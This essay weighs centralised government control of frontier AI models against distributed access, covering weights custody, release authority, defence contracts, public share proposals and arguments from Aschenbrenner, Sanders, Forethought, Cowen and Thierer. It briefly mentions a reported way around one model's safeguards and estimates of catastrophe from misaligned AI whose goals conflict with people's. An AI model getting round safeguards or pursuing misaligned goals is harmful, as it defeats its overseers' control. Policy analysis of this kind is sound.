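# Government control of frontier AI or distributed access: who holds the models, and how control can be taken back

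## What it means to hold and control a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build all of them, and the strongest come from the American developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Governments increasingly treat these models as a matter of national security, because a system that can write and repair software can also find the flaws that let intruders in. This has led to a dispute over who should hold the models. Some people want a centralised project, a single state-controlled programme that would hold a country's or an alliance's most capable models. Others want distributed access, in which several independent holders own, or can use, models of comparable capability. Both sides also have to consider whether, once a government has taken control, a new government, a legislature or a court could end that control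 if it wanted to.

The word "control" covers several different things here, and different people can hold each of them.

### Weights, computers, access and release

Developers train a model by running a very large computation over text, images and other data, adjusting the numbers inside the model to improve its outputs. The learned numbers are called the model's weights and are stored in a file. Anyone with a copy of this file and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

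The file containing a frontier model's weights does nothing by itself. The model runs on many specialised chips at once, in a data centre that the developer owns or, often, rents from a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft. Custody means physical and technical possession of both the weights and the computers that run them.

Most users neither hold nor control the model they use. They reach it through a website, an app or an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Their questions go to a data centre, which sends back answers while the weights stay there. The company can watch this traffic, limit it or cut it off. Some developers instead publish their weights for anyone to download. These are called open weights, and nobody can recall them once they are published.

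Release authority is the power to decide whether a company may offer a model, to whom, and when the company must withdraw it. The developer normally has this power, but a government can claim it without having access to the model file.

Suppose a company trains a model and owns the weights but has no data centre, so it stores them on machines rented from a cloud firm. A hospital pays the company for access to the model, which it uses to draft letters to patients. A government agency has the legal power to forbid the release of any model it considers dangerous. The company can alter the model, set its price or retire it. The cloud firm can switch it off within minutes but has no right to sell it. The hospital can use the model but could not keep it running if the company ended the service. The agency's decision to forbid release would bind all three, even if the agency had never seen the weights.

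In June 2026, the US government acted against two Anthropic models, and the company took them offline. Public reporting suggests that AWS alerted officials to a possible way around one model's safeguards, according to *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a 2026 analysis in The Cairo Review. The analysis concludes that cloud companies may become "quasi-regulators", and that the release of models may come to depend on developers, cloud firms and governments together. It also finds no settled answer to who had the authority to decide.

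### How far state control can go

Nationalisation, the transfer of a private company or its assets into state ownership, is the strongest of many forms of government control. The Cairo Review describes the steps that come before it.

The mildest form of government control is visibility. Developers report their large training runs and computing clusters, disclose incidents and let officials test their models. In the United States this began in 2023, when President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers to share safety-test results. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. A further order in June 2026 rejected any licensing regime but opened a voluntary 30-day channel for officials to examine a model before release. Under this form of control, the developer keeps custody of the model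 and the authority to release it.

Under conditional permission, release authority starts to shift to the government, which has a say in which models are released and who may use them, through lists of trusted users, identity checks or limits on publishing weights. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Anthropic's Mythos, a model for cybersecurity professionals, was still available only to some "trusted" American organisations.

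Operational integration goes further by making models part of the daily work of defence and intelligence agencies, with classified development, secure facilities and government priority over chips and electricity. Custody also begins to spread at this point, because copies run on machines inside government networks.

The Cairo Review treats government ownership as a last resort, for a crisis or for when all milder measures have failed. A takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability, competition law and constitutional law that no government could settle quickly. Washington might still move toward one if a model crossed a widely recognised danger threshold, officials learned of a major training run too late, the military came to depend on the models, or there was a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough. A government can also buy a minority stake, an idea President Trump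 has floated.

These steps are ranked by depth of control, and governments don't reliably take them in that order. The Pentagon signed its first contracts with the leading developers in July 2025, almost a year before the voluntary testing channel existed, so parts of the American state were integrating frontier models into military work before the government had a regular way to examine them.

In 2024, AI governance researchers gave the name "soft nationalisation" to growing state control over private developers through rules, contracts and pressure, without ownership. They expected US officials to adopt measures one at a time, from a list of thirteen kinds, and stop once they had the particular control they wanted. They rejected the popular view that Washington would gather all frontier research into one programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, because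 they thought the companies were worth too much and had tied their AI research too closely to the rest of their business.

That forecast has held up well on direction but looks too slow on pace. The developers are still private, and since 2024 the government has used pre-release testing, restrictions on customers and defence contracts, all of which were on the list. But in one of the researchers' invented scenarios, meant as an illustration and not a prediction, the United States commits to drawing developers into defence work only after a Chinese advance in late 2029. One objection at the time was that the legal and financial obstacles to a full takeover might shrink fast if a government came to believe that AI far beyond human ability was close. That objection remains open, and nothing in 2026 has tested it, since the June order, as The Cairo Review describes it, dealt mainly with cybersecurity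 and critical infrastructure.

### Who holds what in December 2026

The best model available to the public at the start of December 2026 was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared it with the best open-weight models on an index that puts releases from different years on one scale. Fable 5.2 scored 368. The leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

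The delay is longer in cyber capability, the field that most worries security officials. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind closed models on cyber tests.

Both comparisons leave out the models that developers keep to themselves. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources, reports that the two companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than any they sell. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproven for more than 150 years. Staff at both companies are debating whether future frontier models should stay internal permanently. If "frontier" means the most capable models in existence, then very few companies hold them, and their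 lead over everyone else exceeds three months by an amount outsiders cannot measure.

The US government owns none of these models, but it uses several. For *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) obtained more than 400 pages of paperwork on the July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the developer of the Grok models. Each agreement was worth up to $200 million and paid for prototypes, which became the basis of the AI tools now running across the Pentagon's classified networks. In May 2026, eight companies agreed to put their technology on those networks "for lawful operational use" (DefenseScoop, 2026). They included model developers such as OpenAI and Google, and firms that mainly supply computing, such as Oracle and AWS. Anthropic was not among them because of a dispute over military uses of its models. By September, the Pentagon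 had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

Classified networks are separate from the public internet, so a model that serves them has to run on machines inside them. The developer still owns the model, but the copy is inside the government's network. Having a copy there does not guarantee that the government will use it well. The Pentagon also runs an unclassified portal, GenAI.mil, and Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini there in August. One official told Vincent that twenty minutes with a commercial Claude subscription at home matched four hours of work on government systems, where the portal offered no API and no way to build agents, programs that carry out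 tasks on their own.

### How China steers its developers

China's leading developers are mostly private as well. The state could seize them more easily than Washington could seize Anthropic, but it has less need to. The Cairo Review calls the Chinese method "state steering", in which the government registers models, sets rules for data, reviews security, directs public purchasing, allocates computing power and gives guidance through party channels. Seizure might also drive away the engineers and slow the experiments that make these companies valuable to the state.

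In April 2026, China's state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. The Straits Times reported that over the following months the commerce ministry led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones. Officials also raised the idea of limiting who may fund domestic AI start-ups.

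In October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft treats having a model differently from using one: it covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through APIs, websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies had to start registering certain transfers immediately, before the rules were final. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster soon announced that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to publish models openly and license them overseas, as ChinaTechNews reported in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Beijing is thus gaining some authority over the release of models that the companies still hold. The draft exempts technology that is already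 public, which is realistic because a government cannot take back files that people around the world have downloaded.

American developers work more closely with their country's military than Chinese developers appear to. American models already serve the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, whereas the Cairo Review found no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved in their country's military industry. Such ties would be hard to see from outside China, so the contrast deserves some caution.

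### Three ways for control to end

Revocation means ending a holder's control. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) points out that different people have the ability to build frontier systems, the ability to check them and the authority to stop them, and that no structure connects them. The paper is about stopping AI systems, but the same gap matters to anyone who wants to end a state's control over them, because each route to revocation relies on different people.

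The quickest way to end a government's control is for a successor to give it up, which may take only a signature. President Trump cancelled Biden's 2023 order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Seventeen months later, his administration had its own testing channel. A government that drops a power can come to see it as useful after a while in office.

A legislature or a court can take control away from a holder who wants to keep it. Anthropic, for example, has asked the courts to overturn the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. The legislature or court must know that the control exists, which secrecy can prevent, and must have the legal power to end it. It also needs officials who will obey.

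Control can also lapse by law. A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, so the holder has to win a vote to keep the power, while opponents only have to block renewal. This safeguard is weaker if renewal becomes a habit, since legislatures can renew an expiring power with little debate.

All three routes work well enough for release authority, which exists only as a legal power. Custody is harder, because weights are a file that can be copied. A government that hands back a model, unlike one that hands back a mine or a factory, may still have a copy on a backup drive or in another agency's data centre, and the copy works as well as the original. An inspector can count factories but has no comparable way to prove that no copy exists. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that where a decision cannot be reversed, meaningful control exists only before the point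 of no return, and copying the weights can be such a point. The computers are easier to police than the weights, because a frontier model needs a large, stationary installation of chips that uses a lot of electricity.

Unlike a mine, a copy of a model also loses its advantage as newer models appear. By Raschka's figures, the leading public model at the start of September 2026 had a free, downloadable equal by early November. If a government seized the weights but lost the people who train the next version, its lead would disappear within months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave this pace of change as a reason not to depend on a single supplier, telling reporters that "every month this industry changes". The old copy could still do everything it could do on the day of the seizure, including reading intercepted messages and searching for flaws in software that nobody has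 updated.

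## The case for putting the most capable models under one government

People who want a government to hold the strongest models usually have one of two worries. Some fear that the models will reach hostile states, criminals or terrorists. Others object to a few private executives deciding how such a powerful technology develops and keeping most of the profit. Both groups may call for state ownership, but they would want the state to do very different things with the models.

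### The security argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known security argument for government control in June 2024, in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He forecast that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. He expected superintelligence, AI much smarter than any human, soon afterwards, and thought no start-up was fit to control it. Most of the argument's five premises are claims of fact, but the last, about who may rightly command weapons, is mainly moral.

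The argument begins with the claim that some capabilities are too dangerous to spread. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent systems to hack better than any person and to help design new weapons, including biological ones, and he thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war. If an American company published the weights of such a system, China could run it, as could any rogue state or terrorist group with enough computers. He doesn't object to open models that trail the frontier by a couple of years, since they spread the benefits. Testers can measure much of what a model can do, but deciding how much danger justifies withholding it is a moral question, because a model that helps an intruder find flaws in a hospital's software also helps the hospital repair them.

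Every additional developer is another chance for something to go wrong. If five companies hold the most capable models, a spy has to get into only one of them, and one careless company can release what the other four would have held back. Aschenbrenner adds that the companies employ unvetted people who could go rogue unnoticed. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the United States might set up and secure a national programme, asserts that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer, though outsiders can't check this. Even if it is true, one holder might not be safer than five, because every spy would then aim at the same target.

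Aschenbrenner also argues that only a state can keep out another state's spies. Adequate security would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff, work inside a sealed facility for handling secrets, limits on researchers' freedom to leave, and physical defence of the data centres. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that without government assistance, developers may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their weights. This is the argument's best-supported premise, but it isn't enough to make the case, because RAND's finding concerns assistance, which a government could give to several companies at once without owning any of them.

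A single project would also end the race between domestic rivals. Suppose a company's tests give ambiguous warnings about its next model and it wants three months to investigate. If a competitor is two months behind, the company would lose first place by waiting, so it has a reason to press on. A merged project would have no American competitor and could use some of its lead over China to investigate. The lead would have to be long enough, however. The best Chinese open-weight model trails by about three months, so a three-month delay would use up almost the whole lead in public models, although American developers' unreleased models may be further ahead. The project's leaders would also have to be willing to slow down. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether the United States should centralise, recommends that they keep the option of abandoning rapid development if evidence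 shows they can't do it safely.

The final premise is that a government has lawful authority over weapons and a company does not. American companies make parts for nuclear weapons, but none may possess a finished one, and Aschenbrenner thinks a chief executive should not command superintelligence any more than the nuclear arsenal. He concedes that the US armed forces could already seize power if they wanted to, but argues that centuries-old laws, courts and habits restrain them, including generals' refusal to obey illegal orders. The AI labs' own governance structures, by contrast, failed their first test. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days. Aschenbrenner therefore wants the government in charge "regardless of the Administration".

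The moral question of whether only an elected government may command such a weapon is separate from the factual question of whether the old checks would still hold. Aschenbrenner's own reasoning gives some cause to doubt that they would. He notes that a chief executive could attempt a coup without employees' help once AI had replaced most of them, and a president might manage without generals in the same way.

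### From the 2024 forecast to December 2026

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, asked lawmakers to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It was the first of 32 recommendations in the commission's annual report, according to MeriTalk. In an interview for Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, said the government would have to work through contracts with AI companies, as it had with industry for the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. The commission left the details to the executive branch.

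The interviewer also asked Kuiken about the danger of people losing control of AGI. He acknowledged risks along the way, but said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese one. His answer compares only two governments, so it gives no reason to prefer the American government to several American companies. Choosing the American government over the Chinese one also doesn't make the system any easier to control.

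Aschenbrenner did not insist on a formal takeover. He thought the developers might work with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or enter a joint venture with the government and the cloud companies. He expected the developers to merge more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). He also expected Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thought all this would be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028.

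Some of what Aschenbrenner forecast has happened. The leading developers have signed defence contracts, and American models run on classified networks. But private companies still build all the frontier models, and they haven't merged. The July 2025 contracts paid only for prototypes, not for a programme to build AGI. Open models trail the frontier by months, not the years he expected. His forecast still has two years to run, so it hasn't failed, but so far the Pentagon has been adding suppliers rather than gathering them into one project.

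Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a prediction and that he wishes the government weren't necessary. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* offers different precedents. Armies depend on electricity, steel, explosives and computers, yet governments mostly buy these from private firms and often aren't the largest customer. States have kept their secrets and their technical lead without the great expense of taking over whole industries.

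The disagreement is about whether frontier AI is more like electricity or a warhead. Aschenbrenner allows for some of both, and expects the government to keep the military uses for itself and let private companies develop the civilian ones once the most dangerous period has passed. He compares this to Boeing, which built bombers for the air force and then used the technology in its 707 airliner. Bombers and airliners are separate machines, but the same model weights can draft a letter or search for flaws in a power company's software. A government that wanted to keep only the dangerous uses for itself would therefore have to control how people use the model, or offer them a weaker one.

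If the US government decided on a single project, it might not have to buy a company. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how a president could use the Defense Production Act to make developers accept government contracts, and then to direct essential materials and services to the project. The companies would keep their shareholders and names, but if the project took most of the available computing power, nobody outside it could train a frontier model. A literal reading of the act seems to allow these steps, but it is contestable whether they would work in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

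### The democratic argument

Aschenbrenner thought the discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs was fairly likely to be what finally led the US government to act. In 2026 the loudest calls for public ownership came instead from anger about jobs and wealth. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* that Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, told other technology executives that the people who wanted to nationalise the labs had momentum. Karp partly blamed companies that boast of replacing their workers with AI.

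Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont made the moral case in an op-ed that June, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. He argues that AI will change everyone's life, so everyone should have a say in it, and that a handful of billionaires now decide with almost no democratic input. He also argues that the public has a claim to the profits, because the companies built their models from the books, songs, code and conversations of millions of people. Hardly anyone disputes the facts about the training data, and Sanders quotes Altman describing them in similar terms. The moral claim is harder to establish, because novelists also learn from other people's books and don't owe those authors half their royalties. Sanders answers that the companies took the work without permission, acknowledgement or payment.

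His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would require any company with at least $200 million in annual AI sales to pay a one-time tax of half its shares into a public fund. Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. Their duties would include worker welfare, public safety, fair competition and keeping the fund solvent. In the op-ed, Sanders had spoken of the federal government voting the shares and filling half the seats on each company's board. The bill would give the votes to the independent commission instead, so the president would have less direct control over the companies.

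With exactly half the votes, the commission could block an ordinary shareholder decision but would need support from some private shareholders to pass one. The companies would keep custody of their models and continue to compete, though the commission would own half of each company.

Sanders's office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual dividend would pay more than $1,000 a person at first. It also said that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if share prices fell. That is only partly right, because although taxpayers would have paid nothing for the shares, a fund that owns half of a company loses half of any fall in its value, and the dividend would shrink. In June 2026, Roll Call judged in *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* that the bill was unlikely to pass under Republican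 control of Congress, although the idea of sharing AI profits had supporters in both parties and in the industry.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders go further. If the companies fail, they propose that the US nationalize them and split each in two. The part that invents and develops models would become a national laboratory overseen by Congress, in the tradition of the institutions that developed US spaceflight and nuclear power. Local or regional public utilities would own the data centres and run them like a water or electricity supply, with strict rules on prices. The laboratories would pay researchers civil-service salaries, take no advertisers' money to promote brands, train only on properly licensed data, and aim for useful products rather than AGI. Switzerland,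 Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs, but this proposal would put the US government in charge of two of the world's three strongest developers.

Schneier and Nathan Sanders expect the companies to fail because a frontier model costs a great deal to train and loses its value within months. The best models perform much alike, which holds down prices, and Chinese and open-source competitors give away models that are only a few months older. As of June, the companies' finances were mixed. Lichtenberg reported that OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, but that Anthropic was heading for its first profitable quarter, with annualised revenue near $47 billion. Civil-service pay is another problem for the proposal. Researchers who refused it could join any private labs that remained, and without them a public laboratory might soon be running last year's models.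 This is one form of the common objection that governments build badly.

Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who covers national security, wants the government to take over the AI companies without waiting for a collapse or paying the owners. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that can't be left in the hands of oligarchs. He criticises a draft bill backed by Anthropic under which, by his account, regulators could block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. He also cites an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Ackerman isn't sure whether to believe such forecasts or treat them as a way to inflate share prices, and most people can't see inside the labs to find out. He thinks either possibility counts against the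 present owners.

Many readers took the column for a bailout plan, so Ackerman republished it three days later with a new introduction, as *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026). He explained that the owners should get nothing. He calls the matter a "sovereignty question" and names the Defense Production Act as the means. The law makes this difficult, because the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property, and the powers that Hastings-Woodhouse describes let a president command contracts and supplies but not take ownership. A president who followed Ackerman's advice might gain control of what the companies produce, but probably couldn't acquire the companies for free.

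### Public stakes, with and without votes

The Trump administration has considered a much smaller public share. In June 2026, NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* reported that officials had held preliminary talks with AI companies about the government acquiring some of their shares. Altman had first suggested the idea to Trump in early 2025. The companies would hand over the shares voluntarily, and the government might pay the returns to households, but the legal mechanism was unclear. Trump endorsed the idea within days, calling it a partnership. By the Cato Institute's estimate, his administration already held stakes in about 20 private companies, including the chipmaker Intel.

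In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Altman was proposing that every leading AI company give the government a 5% stake. A 5% stake in OpenAI alone would have been worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House, according to *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026).

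A 5% stake would give the government a financial reason to help an AI company grow, without changing who holds the weights or who decides on a release. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) gave the example of a 2% share in a company worth $3 trillion, which would be worth $60 billion. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, told NOTUS that a government that is both shareholder and regulator might hesitate to enforce safety rules that lower the value of its investment. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, complained that the stakes under discussion were too small and, like Senator Sanders, wanted half.

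David Sacks, until recently Trump's adviser on AI, opposed public stakes in AI companies and warned of a fusion of corporations and government. According to Axios, he was partly concerned about what the stakes would mean with Democrats in power. Few supporters of the stakes have addressed this concern. Any rights a government acquires with its shares pass to the next government, even one that its supporters would not have trusted with them.

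In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (2026), S. Yash Kalash of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposes holding shares in AI companies in a public fund meant to be safe whoever controls it. The fund would be separate from any ministry that regulates or buys AI. Its votes would be capped or suspended, and it would either take no board seats or fill them with independent trustees whose only task was financial. The government would have no special power over models' outputs and could not shield the companies from competitors, lawsuits or bankruptcy. The returns could pay for public computing capacity, retraining or a citizens' dividend like the one Alaska funds from oil revenue.

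This would share the gains of AI but leave the executives in charge, so it answers only half of Senator Sanders's complaint. Kalash thinks companies might like it because giving up a few percent of their equity could be cheaper than facing harsh regulation or a break-up. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) had already suggested a public wealth fund. Suspending the votes would stop a government from using its shares to influence a model's political opinions. It would do less about the conflict Purser described, because if millions of voters received an annual payment that rose and fell with AI share prices, politicians would have a reason to protect those prices even if the fund could not vote.

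### Where the two arguments conflict

Opponents of state control tend to treat the two arguments as one. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes them as the latest in a long series of demands for political control of new technology, usually justified by safety, security, jobs and shared wealth. But a government would struggle to act on both arguments, partly because the two groups of supporters disagree about what the models are.

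Aschenbrenner expects a weapon that will make the American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. If he is right, an open national laboratory would give that weapon to everyone. Schneier and Nathan Sanders think AGI is fanciful and describe today's models as near-commodities that competitors give away, which would mean the developers have few secrets worth guarding at a sealed site. Evidence can eventually settle this. The growing power of the developers' unreleased models supports Aschenbrenner, but open models trail them by only a short time, which supports Schneier and Sanders.

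Under the security argument, the government should keep the most capable models away from most customers, at least for a time, but those customers would supply the profits that the public is supposed to share. Senator Sanders's commissioners would have to protect public safety while keeping the fund solvent, and every release they blocked could reduce the dividend.

The sharpest conflict is over secrecy. In Aschenbrenner's plan, researchers would work under constant monitoring at a site closed to the public. Schneier and Nathan Sanders want the most important models to be open and transparent, and Senator Sanders wants workers, parents and teachers to make decisions that executives now make in private. A government could take over the labs and still make those decisions in private. The Manhattan Project is an awkward model because neither Congress as a whole nor the vice-president knew about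 it. Aschenbrenner sees the problem and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. Hastings-Woodhouse would add a board of technical experts with legal power to block the training of new models, and protected channels for staff to object.

These measures would let a few representatives watch the project for the public. The government could also publish the project's budget, rules of use and some safety results without releasing the weights. That might satisfy someone who mainly wants to know who is in charge, but it wouldn't give the public much say over the most dangerous capabilities. Suppose the project finds that its newest model can break into the control systems of most power grids. Its leaders would have good reason to tell only a few officials until engineers had repaired the systems. In the meantime, voters might elect a new government without knowing that it would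 control a model with this capability.

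## The case for spreading models among many holders

Some people want to spread the strongest models among several holders because dangerous capabilities would then be harder to keep secret. If several independent developers had models that could break into power grids, none could hide this for long, because the others' researchers would probably discover it too. Other supporters think governments build software badly or abuse control over information, and some want copies of the models that no government can take away.

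### One project compared with several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025) is a rough research note on what would change if all western AGI development merged into a single project. The researchers thought a merger would probably reduce racing between western companies and make power more concentrated. They couldn't tell how large either effect would be, or whether a merger would make the weights safer from theft.

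The researchers expect less benefit from ending the domestic race than supporters of a merger do. Teams inside one project may still compete, and regulation could slow several companies down without merging them. Competition can also push companies towards safety. A company that wants to look more responsible than its rivals may publish its safety research, and has a reason to look for faults in their models. It will also build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. Telling the difference is hard, though. A hospital can judge whether a model drafts good letters but can hardly check whether it would help someone design a pathogen.

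Pooling all western computing power in one government project could ease the race with China or intensify it. The project might gain a longer lead and then be able to pause, so moving faster early on could mean less racing later. But China might respond by merging its own developers or by trying to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy and a loss of new ideas might also cancel out the speed gained by pooling computers. And a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it politically hard to pause when a pause was most needed.

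Forethought's researchers worry more about concentration of power. If the project had no western competitors, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose its misconduct, or a commercial reason to do so. The public would probably get less access to advanced AI, since a company with rivals has to sell its best systems to keep up, while a monopoly can hold them back. The project would also become closer to the White House than several companies could, because the president would have to divide limited time among them.

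A government could build checks into a single project, such as letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access to them, or barring it from political lobbying and investing in the media. Forethought objects that such checks would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and therefore easier to reverse. Suppose the project's charter requires it to sell each new model to the public within three months. A president who wants to keep the newest one for the intelligence agencies could waive the rule, and the project would lose no customers because they would have nowhere else to go. If one of three competing companies held back its model, customers could move to the other two without waiting for anyone to enforce a rule.

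Competition, however, pushes developers only toward what customers will pay for, and the government is a large customer. When Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over military uses of Anthropic's models, other suppliers took over most of the classified work. Having several developers made it easier for the government to do without the one that resisted. Competition also depends partly on policy. Forethought's researchers cite antitrust law as one reason to expect more than one project, but a government that wanted a merger could choose not to enforce that law.

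Their best guess is that centralising would probably do more harm than good, because concentrated power is dangerous. They hold this view loosely, and their firmest conclusion is that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good. They might be wrong if only a single project could be made secure, if regulation failed to restrain competing companies, or if China couldn't keep up with a merged American effort. They might also be wrong if someone designed a single project with checks that worked, though they haven't seen a convincing plan for one.

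The conclusion also depends on which disaster seems more likely. The researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what people want) below 10%. Someone who put it at 50% could accept most of their reasoning and still prefer a single project, if they thought that project was more likely to slow down in time.

They think the choice between one project and several matters less than how well either is run. A central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models close to its best with companies that would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several developers could stay independent but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

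Forethought's researchers dispute the argument, made by some supporters of a merger, that it will happen anyway and so governments should shape it early. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If training a system costs $100 billion and the market for it is worth $250 billion, two companies can split the market and both make a profit. The researchers take more seriously the possibility that one developer's AI will start improving itself and leave everyone else behind. To prevent this, a government could require the leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best. It could also make the leader sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips.

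### Whether a state could build the models

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in his March 2026 Free Press column *How to lose the AI arms race*, which TBPN Digest summarised under the same title (2026), that nationalising AI development would hand America's lead to its competitors. He mostly doubts that governments have the capacity to do the work. He says that private companies built the strongest models, even in China, where the state is far more involved in the economy, that the best researchers earn tens of millions of dollars, and that governments have a poor record of building advanced software at scale. He expects bureaucratic procurement to destroy the companies making the progress. Cowen is a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board, which he disclosed in *A Dangerous Turn in AI*.

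This is a good argument against a national laboratory on civil-service pay. It is weaker against the kind of project Kuiken described, in which the government would work through contracts and researchers could stay at private companies on private salaries. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* describes a forecasting exercise whose participants doubted that the government could manage AI development directly, because the talent is specialised and dispersed. If AI systems take over more of the research, progress will depend less on scarce human talent and more on chips and electricity, which a state can commandeer more easily.

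Cowen also has a moral objection to a government with unrivalled AI. At the end of the column, posted in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), he says the biggest risk is that such a government "becomes the bad guy itself". He cites the Vietnam War as evidence that the United States is not always a force for good, and thinks it might behave worse if nothing constrained it. But he also wants careful military procurement, so that private advances serve national security. Private ownership does little to restrain the government abroad if the companies sell the armed forces everything they build, so it helps only if they can refuse some requests and survive.

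### What governments did with control over communications

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, bases his case on the history of communications. Over the past century, American regulators controlled the industry through public ownership of the airwaves, licences, price controls and limits on new entrants. Thierer argues that this created protected monopolies and reduced consumers' choices.

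Thierer takes his explanation from the economist Alfred Kahn, who argued that an agency responsible for an industry's performance gradually comes to equate the public interest with the interests of the companies it relies on. In the late 1970s, President Carter appointed Kahn to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airline routes and prices. Kahn decided that the airlines' influence was too entrenched to reform, and helped abolish the board. Officials responsible for a national AI project would have a similar reason to protect it from a newcomer with a better model.

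State control of AI would also affect speech, since millions of people get information from these models. Thierer points out that Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and late-night hosts' comments about Trump. He adds that the administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. He expects officials with similar influence over AI companies to pressure those companies over what their models tell people.

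Those broadcasters and U.S. Steel were private companies, however. Thierer's examples show that officials can pressure companies the government doesn't own, so keeping AI developers private would not be enough to protect their models' answers. Twenty developers are harder to intimidate than one, but the difference is smaller if all twenty need the same licence. Thierer prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to every industry, which would give officials fewer ways to punish a particular company. His main example of success, the internet, also complicates his case, because it grew out of a network that the Pentagon paid for, which shows that public money and private competition can coexist.

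### A handful of unelected executives

A common reply to Cowen and Thierer is that voters can remove a president who misuses a model, but not the unelected people who run the AI companies, such as Sam Altman. TBPN Digest similarly argues that treating the Anthropic dispute as a fight between the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth leaves out the voters.

Legislators can regulate a company without owning it, which gives voters some influence. A regulator may also find it easier to be strict with a private company than with a project run by its own government. But both advantages depend on the company being independent of the government. Ackerman doubts that it is, and describes the AI industry as embedding itself within the security state. A company that depends on defence contracts has a reason to keep quiet about how the government uses its models.

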